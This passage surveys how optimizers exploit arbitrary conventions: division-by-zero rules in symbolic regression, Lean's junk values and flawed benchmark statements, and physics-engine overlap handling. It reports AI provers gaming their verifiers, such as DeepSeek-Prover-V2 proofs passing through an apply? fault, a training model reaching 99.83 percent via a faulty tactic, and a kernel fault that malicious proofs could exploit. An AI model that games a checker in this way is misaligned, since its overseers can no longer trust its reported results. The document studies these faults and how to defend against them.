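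One possible reason is that interval arithmetic overestimates ranges and so rejects good formulas. The alternative is to check the constraints at a sample of points, which can miss violations between them. In *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression*, Haider, De França and colleagues (2022) found that sampling worked better for predictions outside the training range and intervals worked better with very noisy data. Neither method is clearly better, although only intervals can guarantee that a formula meets its constraints throughout the declared range.

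More recent work tries to keep the search from getting stuck. *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression* (Haider, Bachinger et al., 2025) starts with a small penalty for violations and increases it during the run, so a promising formula can survive for a while and lose its faults later. Progress from such methods is hard to judge because the field had no established benchmark until recently. *SCRBenchmark* (Bachinger, Werth et al., 2025) proposed one based on formulas from physics, which measures accuracy, broken constraints, and behavior under noise and outside the training range.

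### A quotient without a pole

Instead of checking for division by zero, a designer can choose an operator for which it never arises. The *analytic quotient* of a and b is

a/√(1 + b²)

The square root is always at least 1, so the result is finite for any two numbers and never larger in size than a. For large positive b, the result is close to ordinary division. With a = 6 and b = 3 it is about 1.90 instead of 2, and with a = 60 and b = 30 it is about 1.999.

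At b = 0 the analytic quotient equals a, which is also what the textbook sample program returns for division by zero. The program jumps to this value at a cutoff, but the analytic quotient approaches it smoothly, so there is no special case for evolution to exploit. The switch (x − x)/(x − k) no longer works, because its numerator is 0 and the result is therefore 0 everywhere.

Ni (2013), in *Enhancement of Model Generalisation in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, compared the analytic quotient with protected and unprotected division on six target functions, each with 100 noisy training sets and a test set of 100,000 points. Ni used four types of evolutionary search to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them. The analytic quotient had the lowest average test error every time. In the two types of search that minimized error alone, the reported statistics imply that it beat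 each form of division in 67 to 100 of the 100 paired runs, depending on the function.

The margin was smaller when the search also favored short formulas, which are less likely to contain a pole. Some of those comparisons were unclear after 100 runs, so Ni repeated them with 500 and found a difference. Adding data only where a result is unclear makes a false positive more likely, but the other comparisons are strong enough on their own.

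Unprotected division caused Ni another problem, similar to the one in Feldt's simulator. Many formulas divided zero by zero and produced NaN. Since every comparison with NaN is false, the program could no longer sort its population correctly, and Ni had to give those formulas a very large error.

Ni argues that interval arithmetic can't fully solve the problem of poles because it only finds those close to a training point. But the method, as Kronberger and colleagues describe it, covers the whole range between the lowest and highest values of each input. The criticism does hold for poles outside that range, where the analytic quotient has an advantage because it doesn't need input ranges.

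Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, offer a theoretical reason why both methods help. They prove a limit on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on its training data. With high probability, the gap is at most

C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(log N/m) + a term that depends only on the chosen probability and m

Here m is the number of training points, s the maximum size of a formula, N the number of possible structures and R a limit on the size of the constants. C₁ and C₂ are fixed numbers. B is the largest output any formula can produce, and G measures how much the output can change when a constant changes slightly.

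A pole makes both B and G infinite, so the guarantee is useless. At a distance of 0.01 from its pole, 1/(x − c) has a magnitude of 100 and changes 10,000 times as fast as c. Interval checks and smooth operators limit such values. The theorem covers the worst case, so it supports the direction of the experimental results but doesn't predict the size of the improvement.

### What the analytic quotient can't express

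The analytic quotient differs from division even for ordinary inputs. It ignores the sign of the denominator, so 6 and −3 give about 1.90 where division gives −2. It also doesn't return 1 when the numerator and denominator are equal. Evolved formulas have to compensate for these differences, and Ni found that formulas with the analytic quotient were longer.

A search that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and the analytic quotient can never produce a formula that equals 1/x exactly, even for x between 1 and 2. Every formula it can build is finite everywhere and *analytic*, a strong form of smoothness in which the values on any interval determine the values everywhere else. A formula that matched 1/x between 1 and 2 would therefore have to match it all the way down to zero, where 1/x grows without bound, so it could not stay finite. The search can still get very close to 1/x.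 The remaining difference hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a lot to a scientist who hopes to discover a law that contains a division.

The 1 under the square root is also a convention. Ni tried other constants and found that small ones led to errors like those of ordinary division, while large ones made the errors more consistent but higher on average. The choice of units also matters, as it does for the cutoff in gplearn. With this formula, dividing 1 by a thickness of half a millimeter gives about 0.89 if the thickness is in millimeters and almost exactly 1 if it is in meters. True division gives 2 per millimeter or 2,000 per meter, which are the same quantity.

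In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) object to any method that rules out poles, because many laws in physics and engineering contain them. Their system is a neural network made of mathematical operations. It learns by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its constants in whatever direction reduces the error. This works badly near a pole, because data points on different sides can produce opposite adjustments that cancel out. An earlier version avoided the problem by preventing denominators from changing sign, so it couldn't represent formulas whose denominators do.

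The new system allows complex constants, which have an imaginary part as well as a real one. If a is 0.1i in 1/(x + a), the denominator is never zero for real x, so the result stays finite during training. A small penalty pushes the imaginary parts toward zero, so the network can end up with an ordinary formula that has a real pole.

On four test formulas with poles in the training range, the earlier network had average squared errors between 130 and 1,300, while the new one stayed below 0.00001. PySR, an evolutionary program, had errors of at most 0.0003. A search can evidently learn real poles from clean data, so rejecting every formula with a pole would exclude some correct ones.

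The tests provide little evidence about how safe such formulas are close to a pole, because the researchers discarded every data point with a value above 100. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) describes a method for producing practice formulas with data that similarly excludes the areas around singularities from sampling. A system trained on such data gets no examples from the region where a misplaced pole would do the most damage.

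Garmaev and colleagues also used their method on real vibration measurements from a steel beam, and it located the two main resonances well. But this example doesn't require a true pole, because friction keeps a real resonance finite. The formula they fitted consists mainly of terms of the form A/((ω − h)² + γ), where ω is the frequency, and the denominator never reaches zero if γ is positive. An interval check that treats squaring as its own operation would accept such a term, and multiplying two analytic quotients produces the same shape.

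## Junk values and checker faults in automated theorem proving

Computer-checked mathematics also needs a rule for division by zero. In Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, the result is 0. A Lean user writes a theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users build together.

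Few people write out the elementary steps themselves. They use *tactics*, commands that build part of a proof automatically, for example by simplifying an equation. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted if the kernel works correctly. Users can also write "sorry" in place of a step they want to prove later, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

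Lean checks proofs automatically, so it can score an AI system's proofs without a human grader. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance prover trained this way. The model receives a formal statement, searches Mathlib and tests partial proofs. It gets a reward of 1 if Lean verifies the finished proof and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50 percent to nearly 90 percent.

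A reward like this can go wrong in three places. The formal statement may not match the intended problem, and this is the only place where junk values have an effect. The software around the kernel may wrongly report success, or the kernel itself may have a fault.

### What Lean returns for undefined expressions

Lean's users call the values that Lean assigns to undefined expressions *junk values*. Some common ones are:

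| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| 1/0 | 0 |
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | 0 |
| Square root of −1 in the real numbers | 0 |
| Remainder of n divided by 0, in the natural numbers | n |
| Derivative where a function has none | 0 |
| Sum of a series that doesn't converge | 0 |

Lean's logarithm follows the same rule as Koza's protected one: it ignores the sign of its input and returns 0 for 0.

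Junk values matter when a statement lacks a condition. For example, "for every real number x, 1/x is not 0" is true on paper because readers assume x is not 0. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the statement is false there and cannot be proved. Its negation, "there is a real number x with 1/x = 0", is false on paper but trivial to prove in Lean using x = 0. Adding the condition that x is not 0 gives each statement the same truth value in Lean as on paper.

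Published test problems contain the same mistake. Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath*, found one in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems for testing provers. It concerns the equation x² − dy² = 1, whose rational solutions have the standard form

x = (dt² + 1)/(dt² − 1) and y = 2t/(dt² − 1)

The Lean version doesn't require dt² − 1 to be nonzero. If d and t are both 1, these formulas give x = 0 and y = 0 in Lean, and the equation becomes 0 = 1, so the theorem is false.

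A junk value can also make a theorem trivial. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example from the FormalMath benchmark. A sequence has the property that for every positive n, the terms a_d add up to 2ⁿ when d runs over the divisors of n, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. Every positive integer divides 0, but Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0 while 2⁰ is 1. The theorem's assumptions therefore imply that 0 = 1. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover can complete the proof without doing any number theory.

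### Why a proof can use junk values safely

Despite these examples, Lean's users generally accept junk values. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) explains that such values can mislead only through a theorem's statement. Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive integers x, y and z if n is greater than 2. This statement uses only addition, powers and inequality, so even if a proof divided by zero, its conclusion would still be about ordinary whole numbers.

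Lean can define division by 0 without contradiction because its division is a function that equals ordinary division when the denominator is not 0, and equals 0 otherwise. The rules that would lead to a contradiction have conditions attached. For example, deriving 5 = 0 × 0 from 5/0 = 0 would require multiplying both sides by the denominator, and Lean's rule for that step requires a proof that the denominator is not 0. Similarly, Lean's theorem that n/n = 1 requires a proof that n is greater than 0.

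A Lean prover gets no reward for an intermediate result, however odd, unless it helps to prove the statement. Formula search lacks this protection because a made-up value feeds directly into a formula's score.

The argument fails when the statement itself depends on a junk value, even indirectly. The theorem that Meiburg and colleagues formalized mentions *relative entropy*, a measure of how well an experimenter can tell two quantum states apart. The textbook definition makes it infinite for some pairs of states, but a definition in Mathlib's usual style would return 0 for those pairs, the same value as for two identical states. This would change the theorem's meaning without changing how it is written.

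Meiburg and colleagues instead used a number system that includes infinity. This made the algebra harder, because infinity minus infinity has no sensible value. But it also exposed a gap in the published proof, which had subtracted two relative entropies as if both were finite. They think they could not have caught the gap with the simpler definition. Even their version has a convention, since Lean sets infinity times 0 to 0.

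To know what a Lean theorem means, a reader therefore has to read its statement and every definition it depends on. The reader can skip the proof if the kernel and the software around it are sound.

Earlier versions of Lean avoided the problem by making users prove that a denominator is not 0 before dividing, but this caused other difficulties.

### The 2026 audit of benchmark statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five widely used Lean benchmarks for risky statements. Together the benchmarks contain 6,844 problems, but several benchmarks exist in more than one version, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 entries.

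The researchers wrote programs called *static checkers*, which examine a statement without trying to prove it in full. For division, a checker works as follows:

1. It finds each division in the statement.
2. It tries to prove from the theorem's conditions that the denominator can't be 0.
3. It reports the division if that attempt fails.

Other checkers look for subtractions that may go below zero, contradictory conditions and counterexamples among small numbers. They produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of these Lean could certify a defect mechanically. The largest categories were:

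| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Division without a guarantee that the denominator isn't 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction in the natural numbers that may go below 0 | 796 |
| Function such as a square root, possibly used outside its domain | 540 |
| Integer division that drops a remainder | 538 |
| Added axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample | 79 |

Most findings are warnings, many of them harmless. A checker would report the rule a/b + c/b = (a + c)/b because it has no condition on b. But the rule holds in Lean even when b is 0, since both sides are then 0. Checkers also raise false alarms when they miss a condition in an unfamiliar place, such as a variable's type. The researchers labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms of this kind.

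The totals also count some problems more than once. miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, appears in seven versions, two of which contain the same statements.

Even the 398 certified defects provide little evidence about junk values, because half of them are axioms, all in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can cite it. The audit shows that unguarded expressions are common in these benchmarks, but it doesn't establish how many statements they break.

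When they do break a statement, the effect can be drastic. One FormalMath problem compares two sets, where a and b are positive integers:

- M contains every number of the form a² + 1.
- N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5.

In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N, as the theorem states. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction never goes below 0, so b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4. N therefore becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which is a proper subset of M.

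A false statement lowers a prover's score but can't be exploited, because a correct checker will reject every attempt to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how far such defects lower benchmark scores in general.

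Other defects raise scores by making a problem easier. In one version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, people repaired weakened statements, and the provers in the audit scored lower on that version. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, and their effects may partly cancel out in the overall score.

In training, the model gets −1 on a false statement whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful from it. Chen and colleagues removed the training problems that their starting model could never prove and those that it proved more than three times. They did this to get problems of a suitable difficulty, but the filter probably also removed many false and trivial statements.

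### Flawed statements without junk values

Many formal statements are flawed for reasons other than undefined expressions. The best-known case is problem 124 from a collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved the formal version by itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The formal version lacked a condition, but Aristotle's proof of it was correct and didn't rely on a junk value.

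Problem 124 is also among the 15 Erdős problems that Chen and colleagues list as solved. They write that they left out problems with faulty statements, so they either used a corrected version or missed the flaw.

An older version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, had a similar fault. One theorem concerned an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N, including 0, be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period. The conditions contradicted each other, and a model used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem.

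Qiu and colleagues found four flawed statements in a sample of 40 number theory problems from ProverBench. One was the equation with the zero denominator, two failed to require positive numbers, and the fourth gave the wrong answer to the original problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that a search for junk values alone would miss many errors.

### Faults between the prover and the kernel

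A prover can also get credit for a proof that the kernel never accepted. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025.

The fault involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for theorems that might complete a step. If none does, it prints suggestions and fills the gap with a "sorry" placeholder. Lean normally warns about the placeholder, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear if the proof also contained a certain other error.

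Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced this to an internal convention. Lean can mark a placeholder as the result of an error it has already reported. It then hides later error messages involving that placeholder, so that one mistake doesn't produce a long list of errors. But `apply?` added the mark without reporting an error. When the other error stopped Lean from processing the theorem, Lean hid that error's message. The theorem never reached the kernel, and the user saw no sign of a problem.

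A separate program that rechecks Lean's stored theorems also reported success, probably because the false theorem wasn't there to check.

Users of Lean's online forum noticed the problem within a day, in a discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, started by Jiang (2025). One user pointed out that a proof in DeepSeek's own paper seemed to establish nothing of substance. Participants eventually found three false proofs, two for problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, and one for a miniF2F problem.

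Of the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek released, one was false and the other 438 passed a check for hidden placeholders. The false one was in the validation set, so the reported test score of 88.9 percent didn't change.

It is less clear whether the model had learned to use the fault. Zhu first thought it was a coincidence, then noticed that the smaller DeepSeek model had brought in the arithmetic of infinite sets "completely out of the blue". That arithmetic can cause the second error that the trick needs. But one participant was surprised not to see the trick more often, since it could "solve" anything. Another replied that training had perhaps ended before the trick became common. Three proofs can't settle the question, but they are what one would expect if training had only begun to reward the exploit.

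*Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) describes a model in training that, after many rounds of slow progress, suddenly reached 99.83 percent on miniF2F by exploiting a faulty tactic. All its proofs used that tactic.

The example that Gittis posted appears to prove that 2 is less than 2, using a supposed number b such that 2 < b and b ≤ 2. No such number exists, but the tactic failed to record its choice of b, so the proof could use 3 for the first half and 0 for the second. Lean's display showed that no goals remained, which was enough for the model to get credit. The kernel rejected the proof, but its error message appeared next to the theorem's name, and Gittis had been looking at the end of the proof.

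In both cases the kernel was sound, but the training or testing software relied on something other than the kernel. Kim Morrison, who helps maintain Lean, argued in Zhu's discussion that anyone who scores proofs automatically should confirm that Lean has stored the theorem. A program for grading students' homework already made this check. When Morrison and a colleague ran it on an example of the `apply?` fault, it returned "Declaration not found in submission".

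A grader may still need more than one check. Lean has a command that lists the axioms and placeholders behind a theorem, and it would have exposed the DeepSeek proofs. But Zhu found that in version 4.19.0 the command could report a clean result for a theorem that the kernel hadn't accepted. That version still displayed an error message, so a grader that checked both the messages and the list would have caught either fault.

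Updating Lean fixes some of these faults but can also break existing proofs. The form of the `apply?` fault that DeepSeek encountered disappeared in version 4.13.0, and the developers fixed a related fault for version 4.20.0. But when a forum user ran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in version 4.19.0, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because theorems in the library had been renamed. These proofs were mathematically sound but relied on conventions that had changed between versions.

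### Screening statements before a prover sees them

Static checkers take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also tried language models. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning detected 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. It can still narrow down what a human expert has to read.

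Language models were more useful for sorting the checkers' warnings. On ProverBench, GPT-5.2 cut 427 warnings to 277 without discarding any that the researchers knew to be real.

The audit also recommends publishing problems with the Lean keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Benchmarks usually put `sorry` where the proof should go, which lets other code cite the unproved theorem as a fact, whereas `proof_wanted` displays the statement without letting other code cite it. The audit also advises switching off a feature that automatically declares unknown symbols, because it can turn a typing error into a new variable.

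Chen and colleagues built a check for junk values into training. Their system's sketch model breaks a hard theorem into smaller claims, or *lemmas*, for the prover to work on. A language model then judges each lemma using a list of Lean's junk values. For example, it checks whether a lemma includes an infinite sum without requiring that the sum converge. The judge should reject any lemma that is true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean. One bad lemma gives the whole plan a reward of −1.

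This mainly keeps the prover from spending time on impossible lemmas. The instructions focus less on lemmas that are true only because of a junk value, but these do no harm inside a proof, since the final theorem is fixed in advance and Lean still has to verify it.

The check doesn't protect against a flawed final theorem. To catch such flaws, Chen and colleagues relied partly on people, who removed several Erdős problems with faulty statements. The team also found serious problems in CombiBench and reported its score on that benchmark only for reference.

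The judge's list wrongly gives the logarithm of every negative number as 0, as do Ammanamanchi and colleagues. Mathlib uses the logarithm of the absolute value. A judge that follows the list would therefore accept the false lemma that the logarithm of −2 is 0. Lean would still reject any proof of it, so the result would be wasted search.

MechMath, the system of Qiu and colleagues, has another way to catch bad statements. Before any work in Lean begins, it writes a proof in ordinary language and has a language model check the proof. The ProverBench theorem with the zero denominator failed at this stage.

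### The 2026 kernel fault and independent checkers

A fault in the kernel is more serious than a faulty tactic, because the kernel catches mistakes in everything else. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel fault that the developers fixed on July 28, 2026. The kernel did not fully check certain complicated data type definitions, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows.

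Ramana Kumar found the fault. The release notes describe what an attacker could do and don't report that a trained prover had used it. But a prover that writes whole Lean files can write programs as well as proofs, so optimization could in principle lead it to exploit such a fault.

Lean's developers offer a stricter program for grading proofs, called comparator. It allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some risky tactics. One forbidden tactic, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and relies on the result, so a compiler bug can cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

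Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict checks of this kind during training as well as testing. They add that comparator doesn't solve every problem, citing the `apply?` fault. That example is questionable, because a grader can catch the fault just by looking for the finished theorem, as the homework program did.

The kernel fault is a clearer limit. According to the release notes, an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator.

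Another defense is to check each proof with a second, independently written kernel. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have this fault, but it had a different one that its developers had only recently fixed. Kumar showed that a single invalid proof could exploit both faults and pass both checks.

A second kernel still makes an accidental exploit much less likely. If a model is rewarded only when both programs accept its proof, a trick that fools just one gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Kumar, by contrast, knew about both faults and wrote the proof deliberately. The release notes advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean, and Lean's developers plan to support more independent checkers.

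## Conventions inside physics simulators

In Lean, a junk value does little damage inside a proof because the rules for using it have conditions. A physics simulator has no such safeguard. It calculates each state from the previous one, so an arbitrary value at one step affects everything after it, including the score.

Most simulators advance time in jumps of a few milliseconds, called *time steps*. In each step, a typical physics engine does four things, though the order varies:

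1. It adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity and the push of a motor.
2. It uses the forces to update each body's velocity and position (*integration*).
3. It looks for bodies that touch or overlap (*collision detection*).
4. It pushes overlapping bodies apart.

Overlaps occur because the simulator computes nothing between time steps. A ball falling at 2 meters per second moves 8 millimeters in a 4-millisecond step. If it is 3 millimeters above the floor at one step, it is 5 millimeters inside the floor at the next.

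When a simulated ball ends a time step 5 millimeters inside a solid floor, physics doesn't determine how the engine should correct the overlap, because a real ball never gets that far into a solid floor. With 4-millisecond steps, the engine could push the ball out in one step at 1.25 meters per second, or over five steps at 0.25 meters per second. If the ball keeps that speed afterwards, the choice also affects how high it bounces.

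Designers have to make arbitrary choices at the other stages too:

| Stage | Examples of what the designer must choose |
|---|---|
| Forces | Whether a body can push itself along without touching anything, and what value to use for a property that the user didn't enter |
| Integration | Which formula to use, and how long each step lasts |
| Collision detection | How close two shapes must be to count as touching, and which shapes are too small to calculate with |
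| Removal of overlap | How fast the bodies separate |

### Free energy from the integration formula

The simplest integration formula is the *explicit Euler method*. It takes a body's velocity and acceleration at the start of a step and treats them as constant until the end. For position x, velocity v, acceleration a and a step of length h:

- new x = x + hv
- new v = v + ha

A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is 2π times the number of cycles per second, and its energy per kilogram is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². After one step, the energy is

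E′ = ½(v − hω²x)² + ½ω²(x + hv)²

Multiplying this out produces the terms −hω²xv and +hω²xv, which cancel. That leaves

E′ = (1 + (ωh)²)E

A real spring without friction would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some on every step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a spring oscillating slowly, at 0.5 cycles per second, gains 0.1 percent per step, or about 10 percent over a second. At 5 cycles per second, it gains almost 10 percent per step, and its energy grows about 12,000-fold in a second. Someone who tested the simulator only with slow movements could easily miss the problem.

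In 1994, Karl Sims published work on evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Evolution shaped both their bodies and the small neural networks that controlled their joints. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator calculated motion with a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement. But some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated integration errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

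The formula describes a free spring, but motors drive a swimmer's joints and water slows it down, so the formula can't predict how much energy these creatures gained. It does explain why they gained so much more energy from fast twitching than from slow strokes.

A shorter time step reduces the error but takes more computing time. Even with a step of 0.001 seconds, the energy of a spring oscillating at 5 cycles per second grows 2.7-fold in a second. Many engines now use a faster solution, which is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to update the position. With the original step of 0.01 seconds, this keeps the energy of a spring released from rest within 19 percent of its starting value.

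Another formula uses the velocity and acceleration at the end of the step. It divides the spring's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step instead of multiplying by that factor. This removes the free energy, but it also drains energy from fast movements that might work well on a real robot.

Sims's creatures also exploited other parts of the simulator. In jumping experiments, some knocked together the corners of two of their own body parts, triggering a collision error that threw them into the air. On land, Sims rewarded average speed over ten simulated seconds, and tall, rigid creatures evolved that gained speed by falling over. The falling was physically valid, but the creatures started at full height without doing any work to reach it. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

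Once Sims had repaired these faults, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. Repairs don't always work this well. The physicists whose carbon atoms had all ended up in the same place added a check against this, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

### A time step that depended on the body

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the longest time step it could safely use. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps.

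The physics engine used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few. According to Lehman and colleagues, the lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them up to correct the overlap, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

A simple model shows why the longer steps helped. If the time step is h, a cell moving down at speed v can sink up to vh into the ground before the engine checks for a collision. If the engine then treats the ground as a spring of stiffness k, the spring holds up to ½k(vh)² of energy, although the cell did no work to compress it. Doubling the time step quadruples this maximum.

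In most simulators, a policy can exploit the time step but not change it. Here, the optimizer could lengthen the step by changing the robot's body, so evolution was also searching over a setting meant to save computing time. The researchers raised the minimum body size, changed how the time step was calculated, and added damping where a robot touched the ground.

### How engines separate overlapping bodies

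*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, notes that physics engines differ mainly in how they keep bodies from overlapping and how they enforce friction. Of two engines common in robotics research, MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps, while PhysX treats contact as hard and removes the overlap within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. The PhysX documentation warns that bodies that start out overlapping may separate violently, and recommends lowering that speed.

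In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the engines by placing a simulated can in a basket at 300 positions, with no robot present. In nearly all of these positions, the can overlapped the basket. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 meter per second and moved at least 4 centimeters.

| Engine and setting | Positions where it threw the can | Median exit speed | Median distance |
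|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, the benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed up to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed up to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default correction time of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, correction time of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

Much of the difference between engines comes from their settings. In MuJoCo, the can flew out about eight times as often with the shorter correction time. A third engine, Bullet, pushed the can out of a 20-millimeter overlap at about 1 meter per second by default, but at 10 meters per second after the researchers raised its error-correction setting. In PhysX, making the can ten times heavier hardly changed how often it flew out.

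A gentle correction isn't always more realistic. *Physical AI* points out that soft contact can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. A policy trained to assemble parts could come to depend on that softness.

An engine can also prevent overlaps. Rigid IPC guarantees that no step ends with two bodies intersecting, so it needs no rule for separating them. The analytic quotient similarly removes the need for a division-by-zero convention by never dividing by zero.

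Zhou and colleagues compared Rigid IPC with the two common engines, MuJoCo and PhysX, on 13 test scenes. In one, a heavy cube lands on a light one. No body went faster than about 3 meters per second in Rigid IPC or MuJoCo, but in PhysX the cubes overlapped by 32 millimeters and the light one shot away at 63 meters per second. Neither MuJoCo nor PhysX made a comparable error in the other 12 scenes.

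### A can that flew out of its basket

Zhou and colleagues mainly study a fault that makes PhysX detect overlaps that don't exist. The fault affected RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The benchmark checks whether each attempt succeeded but not why it failed, so a simulator error counts against the policy.

In one attempt, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 meters per second. One time step later, after 4 milliseconds, it was moving at 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The time step is shorter than the interval between two video frames, so a recording would show the can flying but not what launched it.

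The researchers built a tool called SimuGuard to investigate such cases. It works in three stages:

1. It records the robot's commands and the position, speed and contacts of every object at every time step. It flags an object that suddenly speeds up at a contact, unless gravity or the robot could explain the movement.
2. It rebuilds the scene and replays the recorded commands from the beginning. The replay has to match the original exactly, down to the last digit.
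3. It replays the attempt again with one simulator setting changed. Any difference in the outcome must then come from that setting.

Exact replay matters because small differences in a simulation can grow quickly. PhysX can't fully restore a saved state once bodies are touching, so SimuGuard always replays from the start.

One step before the can flew out, its nearest relevant piece was 21 millimeters from a piece of the basket wall. In the next step, PhysX reported that the two pieces overlapped by 27.5 millimeters. The can had barely moved, so the overlap had to be a calculation error.

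To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX works with small triangles and discards any that it considers too thin or too small to be reliable. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, the version in RoboTwin discards it if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, with lengths in meters. The right side, about 0.00000012, is a standard measure of rounding error. But rounding error scales with the size of the numbers involved, while this test uses the same cutoff for shapes of every size. A valid right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimeters fails the test, but it would pass easily if lengths were measured in centimeters. gplearn's cutoff of 0.001 for division also depends on the units.

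Thin basket walls contain many small pieces, which often produce triangles below the cutoff. When PhysX discarded such a triangle, it could stop early with two points that weren't the closest ones. It then chose the wrong side of a piece as the contact surface and treated the gap as an overlap. It removed this nonexistent overlap in one step, which sent the can flying.

A later version of PhysX had a much smaller cutoff, 2⁻⁴⁶, which discards a right triangle only if its two equal sides are shorter than about 0.35 millimeters, but RoboTwin was still using the older version. When PhysX's contact code was run separately on 20 false contacts, the old cutoff reproduced all of them, and the new one removed them all and left four real overlaps unchanged. This is strong evidence that the old cutoff caused the false contacts, because the test changed nothing else.

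### What the false contacts did to the scores

Ejections were concentrated in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. On these tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included an ejection, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks.

The ejections may not have caused all 40 failures, since 19 successful attempts also included one. Sometimes the can landed back in the basket. The researchers replayed the attempts with a gentler separation speed around the moment of ejection. Of the 40 failures, 21 then succeeded, while 10 of the 19 successes failed. The overall success rate rose from 83.1 to 87.3 percent. The replays used the original commands, so the robot couldn't react to the object's new position.

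New attempts in the repaired engine avoid this limitation:

| Policy | Attempts per engine | Successes, original engine | Successes, repaired engine | Attempts with an ejection, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 100 | 89 | 98 | 12 → 0 |
| HyVLA, first run | 100 | 90 | 94 | 10 → 1 |
| HyVLA, second run | 200 | 179 | 196 | 30 → 0 |

The improvement for LingBot-VA could be partly luck. Among the 83 starting setups tried in both engines, eight attempts succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the original. HyVLA's larger second run is better evidence that the repair affects success. The ejections nearly disappeared in all three comparisons. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference to LingBot-VA.

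The fault also affected which attempts counted. RoboTwin first tries each starting setup with a scripted demonstration and skips the setup if the demonstration fails. On the can task it skipped 22 setups, and in 16 of them the demonstration included an ejection. The fault could also change how policies rank. HyVLA ranked first of five policies in the original engine, but the repaired engine ranked all five in the same order as tests on a real robot.

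Here the convention hurts the policy. A false contact usually earns a lower score than an ordinary placement, so an optimizer would not favor it. A policy trained in this engine might instead learn to keep objects away from thin walls, which would not help on a real robot. Someone looking only for suspiciously high scores would miss this problem.

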